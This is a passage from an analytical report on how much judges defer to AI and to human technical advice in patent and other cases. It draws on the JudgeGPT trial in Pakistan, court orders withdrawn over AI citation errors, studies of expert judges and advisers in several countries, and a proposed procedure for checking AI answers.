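The judge in Dane County decided an average of about seven of the trial's cases on each hearing date. A judge who sees the same kind of score every day can learn that it tends to be harsh. A generalist judge may decide only a few questions of obviousness in a year, on subjects as different as a lamp and a vaccine, and so has little chance to learn where an AI system goes wrong. This makes over-reliance more likely in patent cases, although routine can also make people careless, and a judge may examine an unfamiliar kind of answer more closely.

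A bail judge is familiar with criminal records and violent charges and can form an opinion without a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a rule with two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. A judge who already has a simple rule does not need a machine to supply an answer. The judge in the lamp case may have no view on whether a delay would solve the headlight problem until the AI system offers one, so its answer is likely to have more influence than a risk score would.

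**Feedback.** A bail judge may learn within weeks that a released person missed court, though not whether someone who had to pay cash bail would have returned without it. A patent judge may wait years for an appeal, and many cases settle without one. Even a reversal may not reveal that the AI system misdescribed the garden-lamp patent. Judges would therefore have fewer chances to lose confidence in a poor system, which again makes over-reliance more likely, and fewer chances to discover that a system they distrust is reliable.

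The Dane County printout gave the judge a few ratings, a recommendation and the facts behind them. An LLM might give three pages of reasons, and fluent reasons may be more persuasive than a number. But a specific statement is easier to disprove than a risk score. If a tool gives a person a 30 percent chance of missing court, neither outcome proves the estimate wrong. If an LLM states that the garden-lamp patent includes a delay, anyone can open the patent and see that it doesn't. Written reasons could therefore increase or reduce over-reliance, depending largely on whether someone checks them.

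In Dane County, the bail judge had information that the tool lacked and made better decisions than the tool would have alone. A generalist judge in a patent case may have far less information about circuits than the AI system does. Deferring more would then make sense on average, but the judge would be less able to recognise when the system was wrong. A technically qualified judge who worked on lighting circuits is in a position more like the bail judge's.

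Judges can also override a risk score without doubting its accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that a sentence may reflect retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of reoffending. The law on patent validity leaves less room for such considerations. A judge who can find no fault in an AI system's reasons for calling an invention obvious has few other grounds for deciding the opposite, so override rates from criminal courts probably overestimate how often judges would override AI advice in patent cases.

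Opposing experts, detailed written reasons and more time than at a bail hearing could reduce judges' over-reliance on AI advice in patent cases, but only if the parties know what the AI system told the judge or the judge checks its answer independently.

Trade mark cases resemble bail more closely in one respect, because judges seem to simplify them too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2006 study by Beebe of American trade mark disputes. Courts said they applied tests with as many as thirteen factors to decide whether consumers would be confused, but judges appeared to use only two: how similar the marks were and how closely related the goods were. An AI similarity score for two logos would bear directly on one of those two factors, so an error in the score could affect the result more than it would if judges weighed every factor.

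## What judges do with generative AI

Judges choose what to ask a chatbot, whereas a risk score gives them one number to accept or reject, so any study of deference to chatbots has to begin with how judges use them. The best evidence comes from Pakistan, where researchers gave nearly 1,400 trial judges an LLM for their everyday work and kept the judges' questions. The researchers did not study patent cases or measure how often judges followed a wrong answer.

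### The JudgeGPT trial

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a randomised trial of JudgeGPT, an assistant they built with Pakistan's judiciary. The 1,559 participants volunteered from 118 district courts and made up about half of the country's trial judges. Their courts hear criminal cases and land, family and contract disputes. The courts have long backlogs, and Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union.

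The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive JudgeGPT and a course on using it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and a control group of 182 took only the general course. The JudgeGPT course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments. It warned judges about invented citations and taught them to check answers against the sources.

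JudgeGPT is a chatbot attached to a legal library. For each question, a keyword search picks ten passages from 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, and a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family uses them to write an answer. Footnotes in the answer link to the passages, so judges can easily check what a cited case says. Mehmood and colleagues describe platform records of logins and chats, but none showing whether judges opened the footnotes.

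### How training changed use

Judges assigned to the tool-specific course logged in to JudgeGPT about 56 times on average and sent 212 prompts. Those who had JudgeGPT with only the general course logged in about 10 times and sent 25. These totals exaggerate the effect of training, because most judges in the first group had JudgeGPT for longer. Of the 1,197 judges in that group, 487 started in March 2024 and 492 in September, while everyone with only the general course started in February 2025. Mehmood and colleagues also compared the groups 40 weeks after each judge started. By then, judges with the tool-specific course had averaged nearly 60 logins and more than 200 prompts, while those with only the general course had averaged about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts.

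The course also led judges to use JudgeGPT relatively more for improving text and summarising, and relatively less for open-ended legal questions, which the course had described as especially likely to produce invented answers. This should reduce the risk of over-reliance per prompt, but not necessarily per judge, because a judge who sends four times as many prompts will still ask as many risky questions as before unless their share falls by more than three-quarters.

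In the follow-up survey, 55 percent of judges in the control group said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares judges who had JudgeGPT with judges many of whom used other chatbots regularly, so it may understate the difference between using AI and not using it.

### What judges delegated

Judges asked for information in nearly 60 percent of their prompts, for example about a legal concept or a procedure. In about a fifth, they had already decided the substance and wanted JudgeGPT to write, edit or format the text. In roughly another fifth, they delegated the substance, which Mehmood and colleagues define as asking the tool to decide the outcome, produce the reasoning or draft the opinion with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge, for instance, asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail.

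The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* describes this as "only about a fifth" of requests. A fifth of the roughly 135,000 conversations the platform recorded in 27 months would be about 27,000. Very few American federal judges in the Northwestern survey said they used AI to inform or make decisions. The two judiciaries are very different, and chat logs can also include uses that judges would not think to report in a survey.

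The proportion of delegated requests does not measure how often judges deferred to JudgeGPT. Mehmood and colleagues classified the conversations from the judges' prompts alone, without JudgeGPT's replies. The judge who asked about bail may have read the answer, disagreed and decided the other way. A judge who asks what lamp designers knew in 2009 is counted as requesting information, but adopting the answer can decide the case.

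### Whether courts resolved more cases

Mehmood and colleagues could not see official figures for individual judges, so they used annual statistics for each district from 2021 to 2024. They tested whether the number of resolved cases rose more in districts where a larger share of judges had joined the first course in March 2024. For a district where 20 percent had joined, they estimate 1,848 more resolved cases a year, or 6.3 percent of the average district's 29,200.

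The size of this effect is open to doubt. The same estimate implies that an average district would resolve about 32 percent more cases if all its judges took the course. Judges reported deciding an average of 122 cases a month, so each would have to decide nearly 40 more a month. Yet the average active user had only about 11 conversations a month with JudgeGPT. The number of cases resolved nationally also rose by 50 percent between 2023 and 2024. If that rise happened to be larger in districts with more trained judges, the estimate would wrongly include some of it as an effect of JudgeGPT. The paper's summary statistics also appear to contain an error, since they list the largest share of trained judges in a district as 48 and a share cannot exceed 1.

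Trained judges did not report working longer hours, so if they resolved more cases, they must have spent less time on each. As with Shenzhen's caseload figures, even a reliable estimate of the increase would not show whether judges saved time on typing or on checking.

Appeals give only a little reassurance. There were about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and the rate fell by less than 1 percent with a typical increase in the share of trained judges. These appeals went to other judges within the district courts, and it's too early to know how often higher courts will reverse the decisions. A litigant who can't tell that a judgment contains a mistake may have no reason to appeal.

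### How the trial judged quality

As part of their coursework, judges submitted judgments they had written before and after the course. GPT-5-mini, a later OpenAI model, chose the better of an earlier and a later judgment by the same judge, based on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It chose the later judgment in 42 percent of comparisons for the control group and an estimated 59 percent for judges who used JudgeGPT after the tool-specific course.

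This is weak evidence that the judgments improved. Only 259 judges supplied enough material for the analysis, and the 17-point difference is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Mehmood and colleagues also ran a test better suited to such limited data, which gave a p-value of 0.194. If JudgeGPT had no effect under either course, results at least this strong would occur about one time in five.

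Two Pakistani lawyers checked GPT-5-mini's ratings by independently comparing the same 90 pairs of judgments, without knowing which judgment in each pair came first. Leaving out ties, the lawyers agreed with each other about which judgment was better only 73.0 percent of the time, and GPT-5-mini agreed with them almost as often, 70.6 percent of the time. Random choices would have agreed about half the time. Even when both lawyers preferred the same judgment, GPT-5-mini chose the other one in about a quarter of cases.

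None of these ratings measure deference to wrong advice. Measuring that would require identifying JudgeGPT's wrong answers and finding out what the judges did with them. The lawyers saw two anonymous judgments, not the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT. If JudgeGPT misdescribed a land deed and the judge repeated the mistake, the judgment could still be clear and well reasoned, and a lawyer who had not read the deed might prefer it to an earlier judgment that got every fact right. GPT-5-mini may also favour the kind of polished prose that LLMs write, and detection software classified more of the trained judges' text as AI-generated.

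The trial's records might still allow a more direct test. Researchers could find the JudgeGPT conversations about cases whose judgments were submitted, check JudgeGPT's answers against the law and the case files, and count how many wrong answers the judges repeated. They would also need to estimate how many of those mistakes the judges would have made without JudgeGPT.

JudgeGPT's age also limits how far the trial's results apply to current tools. The Decoder notes that GPT-4 predates reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and argues that newer models would produce larger productivity gains because they write better and make fewer things up. Newer models would also give judges fewer wrong answers to accept. But judges might check a more reliable tool less often, and its remaining mistakes could be harder to notice. The over-reliance rate could therefore rise even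 as the number of mistakes fell.

### Summaries and highlights for law students

The form of AI help can matter as much as whether people have it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to find particular text in legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and to judge the complaints' quality. Some students received a one-sentence AI summary, some saw passages that AI had highlighted, some had both, and the rest worked without help.

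Highlighting cut the time students needed by about 30 percent, with no measured loss of quality. Summaries made no difference to speed or quality. Students who had both were faster than those without help, but slower than those who had only highlighting. Judges also have to find the relevant passages in long documents, although this study tested students, and the complaints did not concern patents.

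A highlight is easier to check than a summary in one respect, because it points to the original words. If an AI system highlighted a passage in the garden-lamp patent as describing a delay, the judge would see at once that the passage was about a capacitor smoothing the power supply. A summary could state that the patent describes a delay without showing the judge where. But highlighting does not prevent omission errors, because a judge who reads only the marked passages will miss anything important the system left unmarked. Unchanged average quality does not rule out such errors, since good highlights may have helped students on some questions while bad ones misled them on others.

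In an earlier study described by Nielsen and colleagues, Norkute and colleagues asked two legally trained employees to check AI summaries of complaints. When the system highlighted the words that had most influenced its summary, the average checking time fell from 148 to 83 seconds, and in interviews the employees expressed more trust in the summaries. The added speed and trust are benefits only if the employees still caught the mistakes, and two participants are too few to support firm conclusions about lawyers in general.

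### Court orders with AI errors

Two American federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers alerted them to AI errors. Both explained what had happened in letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His decision contained quotations that did not appear in the cited cases and misstated how some cases had ended. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone, contrary to his chambers' policy. Chambers normally checked citations before issuing a decision, but this draft went out unchecked. He has since put his AI policy, previously only verbal, in writing.

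Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law. He replaced it and at first attributed the problems to clerical errors. He later wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together information from the court file. The clerk's draft went onto the public docket before the final review, which Wingate called "a lapse in human oversight". He now requires a second person to review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

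AI errors can also enter an order through a party's lawyer. American judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, which the judge then edits or signs. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order prepared by the husband's lawyer that relied on two nonexistent cases. The state's Court of Appeals cancelled the order in June 2025 and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that generative AI had invented the cases but could not be certain. The trial judge missed the error, which looking up either case would have revealed. In Italy, a fragment of chatbot text in a judgment became an issue on appeal.

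These cases show that a court can issue a ruling containing AI errors without the judge weighing the AI's advice. According to Neals and Wingate, an intern or clerk relied on the tool, and the later checks that should have caught the mistakes did not take place. The intern and the clerk may have shown automation bias, but the letters do not establish why they failed to check. The judges were also responding to public criticism, which gave them a reason to present the problem as a procedural lapse.

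British judges describe a stricter practice. For *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) held focus groups with 12 judges, including five members of the UK Supreme Court. One said that judges must check everything that goes out in their name. Another said that an assistant might prepare an analysis of the cases or a chronology, but the judge would then read the cases and the individual documents. Reading the documents would expose an invented passage in the garden-lamp patent, but it takes time. The participants saw more use for AI drafting in lower courts with heavy caseloads, where judges have less time to check.

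People may also start checking only after a tool has misled them. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they verified AI citations. Students who had encountered several invented citations rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, and those who had encountered none rated theirs at 2.8. The ratings are self-reported, and causation could run the other way, because people who check more will find more invented citations.

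A chatbot's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to whether its answer needs checking. John and colleagues also gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. ChatGPT was wrong with a confidence of at least 9 on 6.7 percent of the problems, Perplexity on 15.0 percent and Meta AI on 31.7 percent. The researchers had told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have made them sound more certain.

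Withdrawn orders cannot show how often any of this happens. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many orders judges or their staff prepared with AI and how many of those contained AI errors. Courts do not publish the first number. The second is incomplete because the public sees only errors that someone noticed, and technical mistakes are harder to notice than false citations. The known cases also leave out errors that a clerk or judge caught before the order went out.

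### Experiments with wrong advice

No published experiment appears to have given judges or practising lawyers deliberately wrong advice from an LLM and measured how often they followed it. The closest studies measured average performance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people reviewed debt collection cases with an AI assistant. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, so there is usually no opposing lawyer to point out mistakes. The assistant made reviewers faster and more accurate. This is encouraging, but people can be more accurate overall with AI advice and still rely on it far too much, as in the invented example of a hundred claim construction questions.

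The same paper summarises two other studies. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students drafting assignments and found that access to GPT-4 saved them a great deal of time but changed the quality of their work little, if at all. Tan and colleagues had four software IP lawyers use an LLM to check whether datasets complied with their licences. The lawyers saved substantial time, but the researchers did not quantify any change in accuracy. This is the only study of generative AI described here that involved IP specialists, and its task was much narrower than deciding whether a patent is valid.

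A planted-error experiment could use footnotes like JudgeGPT's. Researchers could give judges a simulated case and an AI answer in which one footnote leads to a passage that contradicts the claim it is cited for. By recording whether each judge opened the footnote, they could distinguish judges who never checked from those who read the passage and still accepted the answer. A control group would decide the same case without the AI answer.

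## Deference to technical advice in patent cases

Patent judges received technical advice from people long before AI chatbots existed, and some of their decisions show how they responded to it. The most useful evidence comes from appeals against the American patent office, in which judges with and without technical training reviewed the decisions of a technically trained board. Because the advice came from people, these cases are not direct evidence about AI.

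### Judges reviewing a technical board

When an examiner refuses a patent, the applicant can appeal to a board inside the patent office and then to the Federal Circuit. Miller and Curry (2013), in *Experts Judging Experts*, collected the court's decisions from 1997 to 2007 in cases where the board had refused a patent as obvious. The 67 cases produced 200 votes, because three judges decided each case except one, in which a judge died before the decision. Members of the board, the predecessor of today's Patent Trial and Appeal Board, had to have both legal knowledge and scientific ability.

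The judges voted to reverse the board 28 percent of the time. The board may usually have been right, so this low rate alone does not show over-reliance. The law also required some deference. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the Supreme Court told the Federal Circuit to review the board as courts review other agencies, which means accepting factual findings supported by substantial evidence.

Miller and Curry counted judges as experts if, before joining the court, they had earned a technical degree and belonged to the patent bar, whose members represent applicants before the patent office. In their statistical model, a politically moderate expert was 29 percentage points more likely to vote to reverse than a similar non-expert. Having at least one expert on the panel made every judge on it 39 points more likely to vote to reverse.

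The 39-point difference is very large. About 59 percent of the votes came from panels with an expert. If the raw votes also differed by 39 points, judges voted to reverse about 44 percent of the time on those panels and about 5 percent of the time on panels without an expert.

Judges were also 30 points less likely to vote to reverse when the board had combined several earlier documents, as it would have to do to refuse the lamp patent. Years on the court made no detectable difference, although the judges ranged from newcomers to one who had served 23 years. Hearing many patent cases may therefore not make a judge more willing to question a technical finding. This is relevant to the American trial judges who see many patents but have not studied any science.

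### Why the expert judges reversed more often

One explanation is that judges defer when they cannot check the technical findings themselves. Miller and Curry quote Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, who wrote that a judge's confidence in overruling an agency depends on how competent the judge feels compared with the agency. For example, a judge with no training in electronics might have to accept the board's account of a circuit that a trained colleague could check.

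The finding about combined documents fits this explanation, because deciding whether a designer would have combined two documents is harder than reading one. But only about 16 percent of the votes came from cases without combined documents, and the board may have had weaker grounds for refusing the patents in those cases.

The experts may instead have favoured patent owners. Every appeal in the study was from a refusal, so every vote to reverse was also a vote for the applicant. Miller and Curry had expected the experts to lean this way. They cite research by Lawrence Baum, who found that patent lawyers supported appointing judges with patent backgrounds because they believed such judges would be friendlier to patents.

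Their definition of an expert requires both technical training and a career in patent law, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. A chemist who had never practised patent law would count as a non-expert. A researcher could test which part matters by studying appeals from decisions that upheld a patent, which inter partes review now produces. Judges who trust their own technical knowledge should reverse more of those decisions too, while judges who favour patent owners should reverse fewer.

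Only five judges counted as experts: Pauline Newman, Alan Lourie, Arthur Gajarsa, Richard Linn and Giles Rich. Together they cast about 46 of the 200 votes. With so few judges, the result could reflect something else they had in common, or the views of one or two of them.

The evidence on panels is better in one way. The Federal Circuit assigns cases to panels at random, so cases with an expert on the panel should resemble the others on average. However, the comparison is between only about 40 panels with an expert and 27 without. Miller and Curry's calculations account for the same judge voting in many cases, but not for three judges hearing the same arguments and deciding a case together. The 39-point estimate is therefore probably less certain than it looks.

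The 29-point estimate also does not match the article's published table. The coefficients in the table imply a difference of at most about 18 points for a judge with a neutral ideology score and a smaller one for conservatives, while the article's text and graph show a larger difference for conservatives. A wrongly printed minus sign would explain most of the mismatch, but a reader cannot confirm that from the article.

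Even if both estimates are right, judges without technical training may have started deferring to the expert who joined their panel instead of the board, rather than becoming more independent. Miller and Curry had predicted that non-experts would defer to an expert colleague, and votes alone cannot show whether a judge was persuaded by the colleague's reasons or trusted the colleague's background.

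The study also does not show who was right. Miller and Curry suggest that generalist judges may give agencies too much leeway if expert judges are better at spotting an agency's mistakes. They admit that it is "tenuous" to assume that other agencies and areas of law resemble this one. They also suspect that part of the explanation is that experts are keener than other judges to pursue their political views in patent cases.

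*Zurko* had no detectable effect on the votes, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one. If a Supreme Court ruling on deference had little effect, a court's written policy on how much weight to give AI advice might also have little effect. This comparison is speculative, especially since the Federal Circuit may already have been deferring as much as *Zurko* required.

The study gives some evidence that a technically trained judge would question an AI answer more readily than a generalist would, and stronger evidence that one member's background can affect a whole panel.

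### Chinese technical investigators

China's technical investigators are more like advisers than the American board is, because they help the judges before the court decides. Yang Xiuqing (2020), a law professor, describes their work in *我国知识产权诉讼中技术调查官制度的完善* ("Improving the technical investigator system in China's IP litigation"). They can suggest which technical facts to investigate, take part in inspections, question the parties and sit in on the judges' deliberations. Before those deliberations, the investigator gives the judges a signed opinion, which they may use as a reference.

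Yang's example is a patent dispute between Eli Lilly and a Chinese manufacturer over a process for making olanzapine, a schizophrenia drug. It was the first case in which the Supreme People's Court sent an investigator into the courtroom. The investigator joined the parties in questioning their technical experts, the witnesses and the appraiser, a specialist who gives formal expert evidence. The court then decided that the manufacturer's process fell outside the patent.

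The parties know who the investigator is. Under the Supreme People's Court's interim rules of 2014, the court had to tell them within three days of bringing one in, and they could ask for a replacement on the same grounds as for a judge. But they cannot read the investigator's opinion. China Justice Observer's *Technical Examination Officers* (2020) compares the opinion to an analysis that a judge asks an assistant to write, which the parties also cannot read.

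Courts used investigators sparingly at first. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court set up its investigation office in October 2015. Between then and the end of the year, the court decided 186 technical cases by judgment, and investigators took part in 12 of them (6.45 percent), according to a data report from China IPR (2016). All 12 were challenges to patent office decisions, half about refused applications and half about the validity of granted patents.

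According to Cao, the court had concluded 31,000 technical cases by December 2025, and its 306 investigators had helped in roughly 15 percent of them. Their help ranges from a simple consultation to full involvement in the litigation. The court requires two investigators in major, complex or multidisciplinary cases.

The court credits investigators with faster trials and with a rise in concluded technical cases from 1,430 in 2016 to 4,524 in 2024. The investigators are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because by the end of 2024 they had helped in 4,360 cases in total, fewer than the court concluded that year, according to China Daily's *Technical Experts Help Improve Efficiency of IP-Related Cases* (2025).

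### How often Chinese judges follow the advice

None of those figures measures how often judges adopted an investigator's opinion. The closest evidence is a statement on the website of Kangxin, a Chinese IP firm, that judges reportedly accepted "most of the technical opinions", especially in complex cases. The firm gives no number and does not name its source.

Even an exact figure would show only how often judges agreed with the advice, which cannot establish whether they deferred too much. If judges accepted advice more often in complex cases, the reason could be that technical difficulty increases deference or that the advice is most valuable in those cases.

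Kangxin also reports that no higher court had rejected a Shanghai patent judgment for getting the technical facts wrong. In Beijing, more than 70 percent of the patent judgments that the city's High Court overturned in 2015 had got the technical facts wrong. Investigators may prevent such errors, but other differences between the two cities could also explain the gap. A higher court that takes advice from similar specialists may also repeat their mistakes instead of finding them.

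Yang's research shows why outsiders cannot calculate from published decisions how often judges adopt technical investigators' opinions. A database search for IP judgments from 2014 to 2019 that mention these investigators produced 110 results. Some only list the investigator among the participants, and most of the others state in general terms that the investigator helped the judges examine the technical facts. Even judgments that mention an investigator's opinion do not show how the court's findings relate to it.

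One of the few judgments to describe an investigator's work concerned a software development contract. The developer did not come to court to demonstrate the product, so the investigator examined source code that the court had preserved. The investigator reported that it was impossible to confirm how the software had been deployed, or to set up the website, without the developer's cooperation. Such a report can still be useful, because the judge learns what the technical evidence cannot establish.

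Yang nevertheless argues that investigators sometimes become "shadow judges". An investigator may go beyond explaining the technology and give an opinion on whether a change would have been obvious to people in the field, or whether a product falls within a patent claim. Those are legal questions, but Yang says judges often adopt the opinion and present it as their own finding. Yang has studied the system but does not count how often this happens.

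The Supreme People's Court seems to have had a similar concern. The 2014 rules had investigators identify the disputed technical issues themselves, while the 2019 rules only let them make suggestions. Yang would go further and limit their opinions to describing and explaining the technology. For the lamp, an investigator could then explain what the capacitor does but could not tell the judge that the invention was obvious.

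The court has set a similar limit on appraisers. Li Yanying, in *技术类知识产权纠纷鉴定事项的要点梳理* ("Key points on appraisal in technical IP disputes"), quotes its ruling in a patent case between two electronics companies. The court said that judges must decide legal questions independently, even when an appraisal opinion mixes legal conclusions with technical analysis. Li lists claim interpretation among the legal questions.

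A researcher with access to court files could measure deference more directly. Each investigator signs an opinion before the judges deliberate, so the file should contain the advice separately from the decision, and the researcher could check which of the investigator's mistakes appear in the judgment. The file would not show what the judges would have decided without the opinion.

The investigators' backgrounds could affect their advice. Liu (2021) reports in *Technical Investigation Officer System in China* that some come from the patent office for one or two years. The Beijing court hears challenges to that office's decisions. A former examiner knows both the technology and patent law but may share the assumptions behind the decision under review. According to Yang, investigators from the patent office and from universities may judge the same technical fact differently.

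Investigators' advice is becoming relevant to more kinds of cases. In June 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on technical facts in disputes over new plant varieties. National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues Guidelines for Ascertaining Technical Facts* (2026) reports that the guidelines include a chapter on technical investigation. These cases often depend on whether two plants belong to the same variety, and new filings rose by 57.4 percent in 2025.

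### Technical judges and outside experts in Germany

Germany's Federal Patent Court gives technical specialists a vote as judges. Yang reports that at the end of 2018 it had 55 technical judges and 47 legal judges, with the same rights and duties. A legally trained judge may still defer to a technical colleague, as the non-experts at the Federal Circuit may have done, but only the judges deciding the case would know whether this happened.

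Rauh, in *The importance of expert evidence in Germany*, estimates that outside experts appear in only about 5 to 10 percent of German patent cases, though he expects them to become more important as the technology gets harder. Like the Beijing figures, this estimate measures how often courts hear experts, not how often judges agree with them.

In a 2020 decision, described in a case summary published by WIPO, a court declined to follow an expert. The patent covered a sensor that measures rotation by the tilting of two small masses. One earlier document described everything except mounting the masses on external anchors. Another described external anchors, but for a sensor with only one tilting mass. The challenger's expert said that a skilled person looking for a sturdier sensor would readily have combined the two documents.

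The Federal Patent Court, which has technical judges, disagreed and upheld the patent. On appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which has none, the challenger asked for a court-appointed expert. The appeal judges upheld the decision without adopting the expert's conclusion. They accepted his technical findings but said that whether the second document would have prompted the skilled person to improve the first was a question of law, which an expert could not decide.

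The appeal court may have given weight to the technical judges' view, but it also read the document for itself. The document recommended replacing one kind of mounting with another, and the court found nothing in it to suggest that using both together would help. One case cannot show how often German judges do this.

A judge can easily ask an LLM for more than the German ruling and the Chinese limits let human experts and advisers provide. The judge might ask a chatbot how the garden lamp's circuit works, which is the kind of help investigators give, and then ask whether the bicycle lamp was obvious. Under the German ruling, even a court-appointed expert could not supply a conclusion on obviousness.

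### Advisers in the United States and elsewhere in Asia

American judges can appoint two kinds of technical helper. A court-appointed expert can give testimony, which counts as evidence. A technical adviser helps the judge understand the evidence but does not testify, and may not supply evidence, decide legal questions or investigate the facts independently. Yang traces the adviser's modern role to *Reilly v. United States* (1988), in which a trial court had consulted an economist in a case about a baby's severe brain injury at birth.

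Yang cites 2011 research that found only three federal appeal circuits had accepted technical advisers in more than twenty years. Because the practice is so rare, there are few cases in which to measure how much judges defer to these advisers.

American appeal judges seem to defer to technical training in particular. Kumar cites a study by Matthew Sipe, who found that the Federal Circuit appears to trust the scientific expertise of the patent office's judges more than the legal experience of trial courts that hear many patent cases. That would be reasonable on a technical fact, but technical training is a weaker reason to defer on a legal question.

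South Korean advisers may have more influence than American ones. According to Yang, technical examiners at the Korean patent court have no vote, but their opinions often appear in the court's reasons and strongly affect the result. Japan's judicial research officials used to work behind the scenes, but since April 2005 they have been able to question the parties directly with the judge's permission. Taiwan's technical examination officers can also question witnesses and experts, under the rules reproduced in the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court's *Related Laws & Regulations*.

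The parties can infer something about the advice from those questions, even when the opinion is secret. If an official asks the patent owner's expert about a capacitor three times, the patent owner can guess that the official thinks the capacitor creates a delay, and can correct that mistake before the hearing ends.

### People searching for prior art with machine learning

The closest experiment on machine assistance in patent work is about searching for prior art. In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (2020), Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal had people use a machine learning tool to search for documents relevant to a patent application. They wanted to know what happens when an application omits or disguises useful information, which an applicant may have reason to do.

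The tool tended to find documents whose wording resembled the claims. People needed to know the technical field to get from those documents to the most relevant ones. For example, if the lamp application called its light sensor an "ambient illumination responsive element", such a tool might favour documents with similar phrases and miss an old catalogue that says "comes on at dusk". A searcher who knew about lamps could try other words.

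Missing the catalogue would be an omission error, and the finding suggests that specialists are better at avoiding such errors. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates current LLMs, which are much better at recognising that different words describe the same thing. It also tested people searching for documents, whereas a judge usually receives them from the parties and has to decide what they mean.

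### How an AI adviser differs from a human one

Judges have good reasons to rely on human advisers, and some of those reasons do not apply to AI. The most important differences are in whether the adviser can be questioned and held accountable, whether the adviser's training is known, and whether the parties have a chance to reply to the advice.

A judge can put follow-up questions to a human adviser or an LLM. If an engineer says that the garden-lamp patent describes a delay, the judge can ask to see the sentence, and the engineer will have to find it or admit the mistake. An LLM may correct itself when asked, but it may also invent a quotation from the patent. A human adviser can also inspect the lamp, and may be more willing to say that the evidence is insufficient, as the investigator in the software case did. In John and colleagues' tests, chatbots gave wrong legal answers with high confidence.

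Technical investigators in Chinese courts sign their opinions, and the 2019 rules make them legally responsible for misconduct. The parties can object to an investigator who has a conflict of interest, but they cannot object to an AI system if they don't know the judge used one. The judge is responsible for the decision in either case, but only a human investigator also risks a reputation and career by being careless. This accountability can also encourage deference, because a judge may feel safer adopting an opinion that a qualified investigator has signed.

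A human adviser's qualifications help a judge decide how far to trust the advice. A lighting engineer's opinion on a circuit deserves more weight than their opinion on a battery's chemistry, and a court can choose an adviser from the right field. An LLM answers questions on both subjects in the same confident style, and a judge can infer little about its reliability on either from its general reputation.

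AI is easier to test than a human adviser because a court could give the same system hundreds of technical questions with known answers and measure how often it is wrong. Courts can hardly do that with a busy engineer, and none of the accounts of China's investigators gives an error rate. But a court that used one system for every case would risk repeating the same mistake in all of them, whereas 306 investigators are likely to make different mistakes.

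The parties' chance to reply depends partly on the legal status of the advice, not only on whether the adviser is human. In China, an appraiser's opinion is evidence, and according to WIPO's *Finding of technical facts*, each party can bring one or two specialists to court to challenge it. Neither party could see an investigator's opinion on the same technology. Yang defends this on the ground that the opinion is not evidence and should only explain the technology. That defence is weaker when the explanation is wrong, because the judges may then base a finding on a mistake that the parties had no chance to see.

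| Source of technical advice | Can the parties read it? | Can the parties question the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese appraiser | Yes | Yes |
| American court-appointed expert who testifies | Yes | Yes |
| American technical adviser | Not always | Not as a witness |
| Chinese technical investigator | No | No, but they can object to the appointment |
| AI system that a judge consults privately | Only if the court discloses it | No |

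An AI answer that a judge gets in private is therefore most like a Chinese investigator's opinion, but without the signature, the known qualifications or the right to object. If the court disclosed the answer, the parties could contest it much as they contest an appraiser's report. They could also put the same question to the same system, although the second answer might differ.

These differences show when deference to AI would be less justified than deference to a person, but not whether judges would defer less. Goulas and colleagues found that education experts left larger errors in overly harsh scores when they believed the scores came from an AI system. A researcher could test for this effect in patent cases by giving judges the same technical opinion with the same planted error, telling half that it came from a technical investigator and half that it came from an AI system.

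## Checking an AI answer on a patent question

A judge can check an AI answer on a patent question in seven steps. They draw on European Patent Office (EPO) rulings about chatbot answers that parties relied on, and on experiments with people who received AI advice. No one has tested the procedure as a whole, and none of the experiments involved judges in patent cases.

The times below are rough estimates for the lamp case, where the documents are short. They don't include time spent reading the patents and the experts' reports, which the judge has to read anyway.

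| Step | Failure it catches | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down a provisional view | Anchoring on the AI's answer | 10 minutes |
| 2. Ask a narrow question | A vague answer, or an answer to a different question | 10 minutes |
| 3. Reword the question and reverse its slant | An answer that depends on how the judge asked | 30 minutes |
| 4. Trace each statement to a document | Invented or misread passages | 30 minutes |
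| 5. Remove later knowledge | Hindsight | 45 minutes |
| 6. Put the point to the parties | Technical mistakes the judge cannot recognise | 15 minutes, plus perhaps two weeks' wait |
| 7. Decide, with reasons that stand without the tool | Reasons that rest only on the AI's authority | 10 minutes |

The seven steps take about two and a half hours in total, so a judge who follows them all will probably spend longer on the question than one who never asked the AI. The effort makes sense only if the AI might find something that the judge and the parties would otherwise miss. Extra work can also leave more errors in place, since Beck and colleagues' participants corrected fewer errors when each correction took more effort. A judge who is short of time may do better to trace the one statement that decides the case than to rush through every step.

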